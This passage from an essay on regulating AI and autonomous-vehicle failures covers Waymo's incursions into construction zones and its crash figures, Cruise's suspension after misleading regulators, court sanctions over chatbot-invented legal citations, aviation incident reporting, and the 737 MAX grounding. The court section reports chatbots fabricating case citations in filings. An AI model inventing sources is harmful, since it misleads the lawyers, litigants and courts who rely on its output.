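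Waymo has used narrow limits for other faults. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledges a recall of 3,791 vehicles, for which Waymo limited driving in bad weather while it worked on a repair. A regulator that can only suspend a permit or leave it alone will tend to do too much or too little. California made narrower limits easier to impose in April 2026, when it gave the DMV explicit power to restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather its cars may drive in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

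### What Waymo's crash record can settle

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same 270 million-plus miles. The cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo calculated the figure itself, but others can check much of it, because Waymo takes its crashes from reports that federal rules require and publishes a list of them. The figure for human drivers is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

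This is a good reason to leave the cars on city streets. If average human drivers took over the same trips, the rates imply about three more injury crashes per million miles. Some passengers would take a bus instead, which would lower that number. But the DMV would need strong evidence of a hazard on city streets to justify even one or two more injury crashes per million miles.

The 82% figure cannot show that the cars are safe in freeway construction zones. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and even if it included them, construction zones would make up too few of the total miles to affect the figure. Suppose one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 miles in all, ran through such a zone. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 0.1 injury crashes there. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in these zones, they would have had one. Waymo's total would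 then be 183 crashes instead of 182, and the figure would still be 82%.

The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is not very reassuring either. If each incursion had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance that all 11 ended without one. The people at risk would also be different from those who benefit. Construction workers on foot gain little from a passenger's safer ride across town, and Koopman and Widen raise this objection to relying on total harm alone.

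### Cruise and the missing footage

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors, had a similar permit in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

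The DMV had already taken a milder measure in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the cars collided with a fire engine. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the car's first stop, and they learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video.

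Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had said nothing about the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA intended to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500.

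Cruise addressed the technical fault fairly easily, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision, but restoring confidence in the company took much longer. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it began a staged return, with people driving the cars in Phoenix and then supervising them in several cities. It never resumed carrying passengers without a driver. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. A California State Assembly document still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

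The DMV's suspension contributed to the end of Cruise, but it would be wrong to blame that end on an overcorrection by the DMV. The suspension left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, and the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise itself chose to stop operating in other states, and General Motors later gave up the business. Passengers may have lost a competitor to Waymo that would have become safe. Nobody can tell how likely that was, partly because most of the evidence about the cars' safety came from Cruise.

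The two cases differ most on candour. The DMV's stated reasons for restricting Waymo concern how its cars drive, not what the company told officials. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", though there were 11 in 40 days after 13 in the spring. But the DMV knew about the incidents, so it could reject that description.

### When a regulator doubts a company's word

Regulators can limit a restriction to the hazard only if they know what the hazard is. If a company has withheld evidence about one failure, it may have withheld evidence about others, so regulators have reason to doubt the safety of every use for which they rely on the company's own account. This justifies a broader restriction than the technical fault alone would. The fault in Cruise's cars affected only what they did after a collision, but suspending all of the company's driverless service was reasonable until officials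 had reliable evidence about the rest of the cars' behavior.

The doubt applies more to some failures than to others. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than the human benchmark, the company would have had to hide about 841 of some 1,023 injury crashes, which would be very hard because victims, police officers and hospitals would know about them. But when a car drives through an empty construction zone at night, its own cameras may hold the only record. A regulator should therefore rely least on the company for information about failures that only the company can see.

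It can reduce that dependence by collecting complete video and logs directly, within a fixed number of hours, instead of watching only the clips a company chooses to show. It can also compare the company's reports with police and fire department records. If officials check 50 incidents they know about from other sources, a company that concealed 10% of its incidents would have only a 0.5% chance of having reported all 50. The check works only if the company can't guess which incidents officials already know about.

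Before it returns, a company in this position should have to show that it has fixed the fault and that its reports are now complete. Better software meets only the first condition. The regulator should also penalise concealment much more than the failure itself, because a company that expects to lose its permit for reporting a near miss has an incentive to hide it. Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million, little compared with what General Motors had spent on the company, so losing the permits was probably the stronger deterrent.

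### Courts and invented citations

Courts have mostly responded to a well-known AI failure without banning the technology. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and then standing by those cases. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

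Other judges added their own rules. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned the use of AI to prepare filings in his court, except for search engines. Many courts added no rules because existing ones already made lawyers responsible for what they signed.

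A duty to verify suits invented citations unusually well. If a brief has 20 citations and each has a 2% chance of being invented, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. A lawyer who takes three minutes to look up each citation can find out in an hour, without knowing why the chatbot invents cases or which version she used. A ban would remove the errors only if lawyers obeyed it. Judges can rarely detect AI use when the citations are real, and a lawyer who won't spend an hour checking citations may also ignore a ban.

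Invented citations have nevertheless kept appearing. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about them held several hundred cases by the end of 2025. That year, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from other cases were made up. The problem continued into 2026, and in June AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the lawyers and self-represented litigants responsible had mostly used chatbots.

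Courts are finding more filings with invented citations, so sanctions have not stopped the practice, but they may still have reduced it. If AI-assisted filings rose from 10,000 to 100,000 while those with invented citations rose from 50 to 250, the count would be five times as high but the rate would be half what it was. Opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, so courts may be catching more of them. To measure the rate, a court could check every citation in a random sample of filings each year.

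The count does show a gap in whom the penalties affect. A lawyer can lose her reputation or licence, but someone suing a landlord without a lawyer has no licence to lose and may not know that chatbots invent cases. Software that checked citations when these people submitted a document would probably help more than a larger fine. It would catch invented cases, but not misleading descriptions of real ones.

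### What aviation can teach

In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Two institutions now help prevent this kind of repetition. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. It does not write the rules or punish anyone, so it can criticise both regulators and manufacturers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, removes the names and circulates warnings. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover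 accidents or crimes.

Flying has become far safer since then. Engines, navigation, training and collision warnings also improved over the same period, so it's impossible to tell from the record how much these two institutions contributed. Still, the TWA crash clearly shows the value of passing on a warning.

Independent investigation carries over best to driverless cars, where failures are physical and companies must report crashes. The NTSB and NHTSA are already investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

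A company can replace faulty software before investigators finish studying it. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August and replaced 11 weeks later, on 5 November. An NTSB investigation often takes a year or more, so its report would describe software that Waymo had already replaced.

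A fault may persist in later versions of an AI system. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now asking whether Waymo's update failed, because most of the cars' violations around school buses came after the company said it had deployed the fix. Investigators of AI failures therefore need a preserved copy of the system that failed and a way to run the same test on its successors, both of which accident investigators have usually taken for granted. They also need to publish early findings within weeks.

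Voluntary error reporting is harder to apply to chatbots and office software than to aviation. A pilot who strays from her altitude usually finds out, but many users in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not realise how often their adviser was wrong, and people cannot report errors they haven't noticed. Voluntary reports would miss most of the subtle errors that keep a bad tool in use, so a reporting system for AI would also need random checks and the developer's own logs.

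Protection from punishment might matter even more in offices than in cockpits. Employees will probably not report a chatbot's mistake if doing so means admitting they broke a ban on using it. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an AI error, even if the use broke the rules, while still punishing people who hide errors. Managers would then learn about some of the undisclosed use, but nobody seems to have tested whether the promise would also encourage more such use.

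### Whether graduated responses are too slow

Critics of a graduated response can point out that it suits the company being regulated. The developer has most of the data and engineers, so it can argue that each hazard is narrow and each repair sufficient. It also keeps earning money from the uses still allowed, while the people exposed to the next failure never agreed to be part of a test. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November. A restriction and a promised improvement followed the incidents in April and again in May. A regulator who had insisted on a long freeway ban in May would have prevented the autumn incidents.

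The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded too mildly when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 because flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. It sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the planes for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and airlines had retrained their pilots. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software, so the FAA had based its initial response partly on false information.

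The delay was a mistake, but a graduated response does not have to start with the mildest step. The first restriction should depend on how likely a serious defect is. At a 50% chance of a defect, the earlier estimates for the pharmacy, which count the overdose against the system, were 74 wrong doses a week if it kept using the system, 50 if it stopped completely and 27 if it stopped only for children. If managers could not stop use for children alone at once, they would do better to stop all use and narrow the restriction later. If the chance of a defect was below about 23%, they would do better to keep using the system until the narrower restriction was ready.

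Repeated failures should also shift the burden of proof. After the first incursions, it was reasonable to let Waymo repair the cars and judge for itself when they were ready. After the second, the DMV could have required the cars to handle a set number of closures correctly before they went back. The choice of number matters a great deal. California's general permit rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars, along with a written safety case. But a car as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would complete that distance without an injury crash 83% of the time, and one twice as dangerous would do so 69% of the time. Testing over that distance can therefore expose frequent faults but provides little evidence about injury risk.

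A fixed rule can restrain the regulator too. If the restriction stays until the company passes a published test, the company has a reason to hurry and officials have no reason to give in to lobbying. A deadline for judging the evidence, such as 60 days after receiving it, also prevents officials from keeping a system out by delaying their review.

All this takes staff, and a small school district or clinic will not have investigators or a test set of 300 cases. It can still name the use it is stopping, write down what would lead it to reverse the decision, and set a review date, as New York City did with its one-year moratorium. It can also use evidence from larger institutions that run the same system, if they publish their findings.
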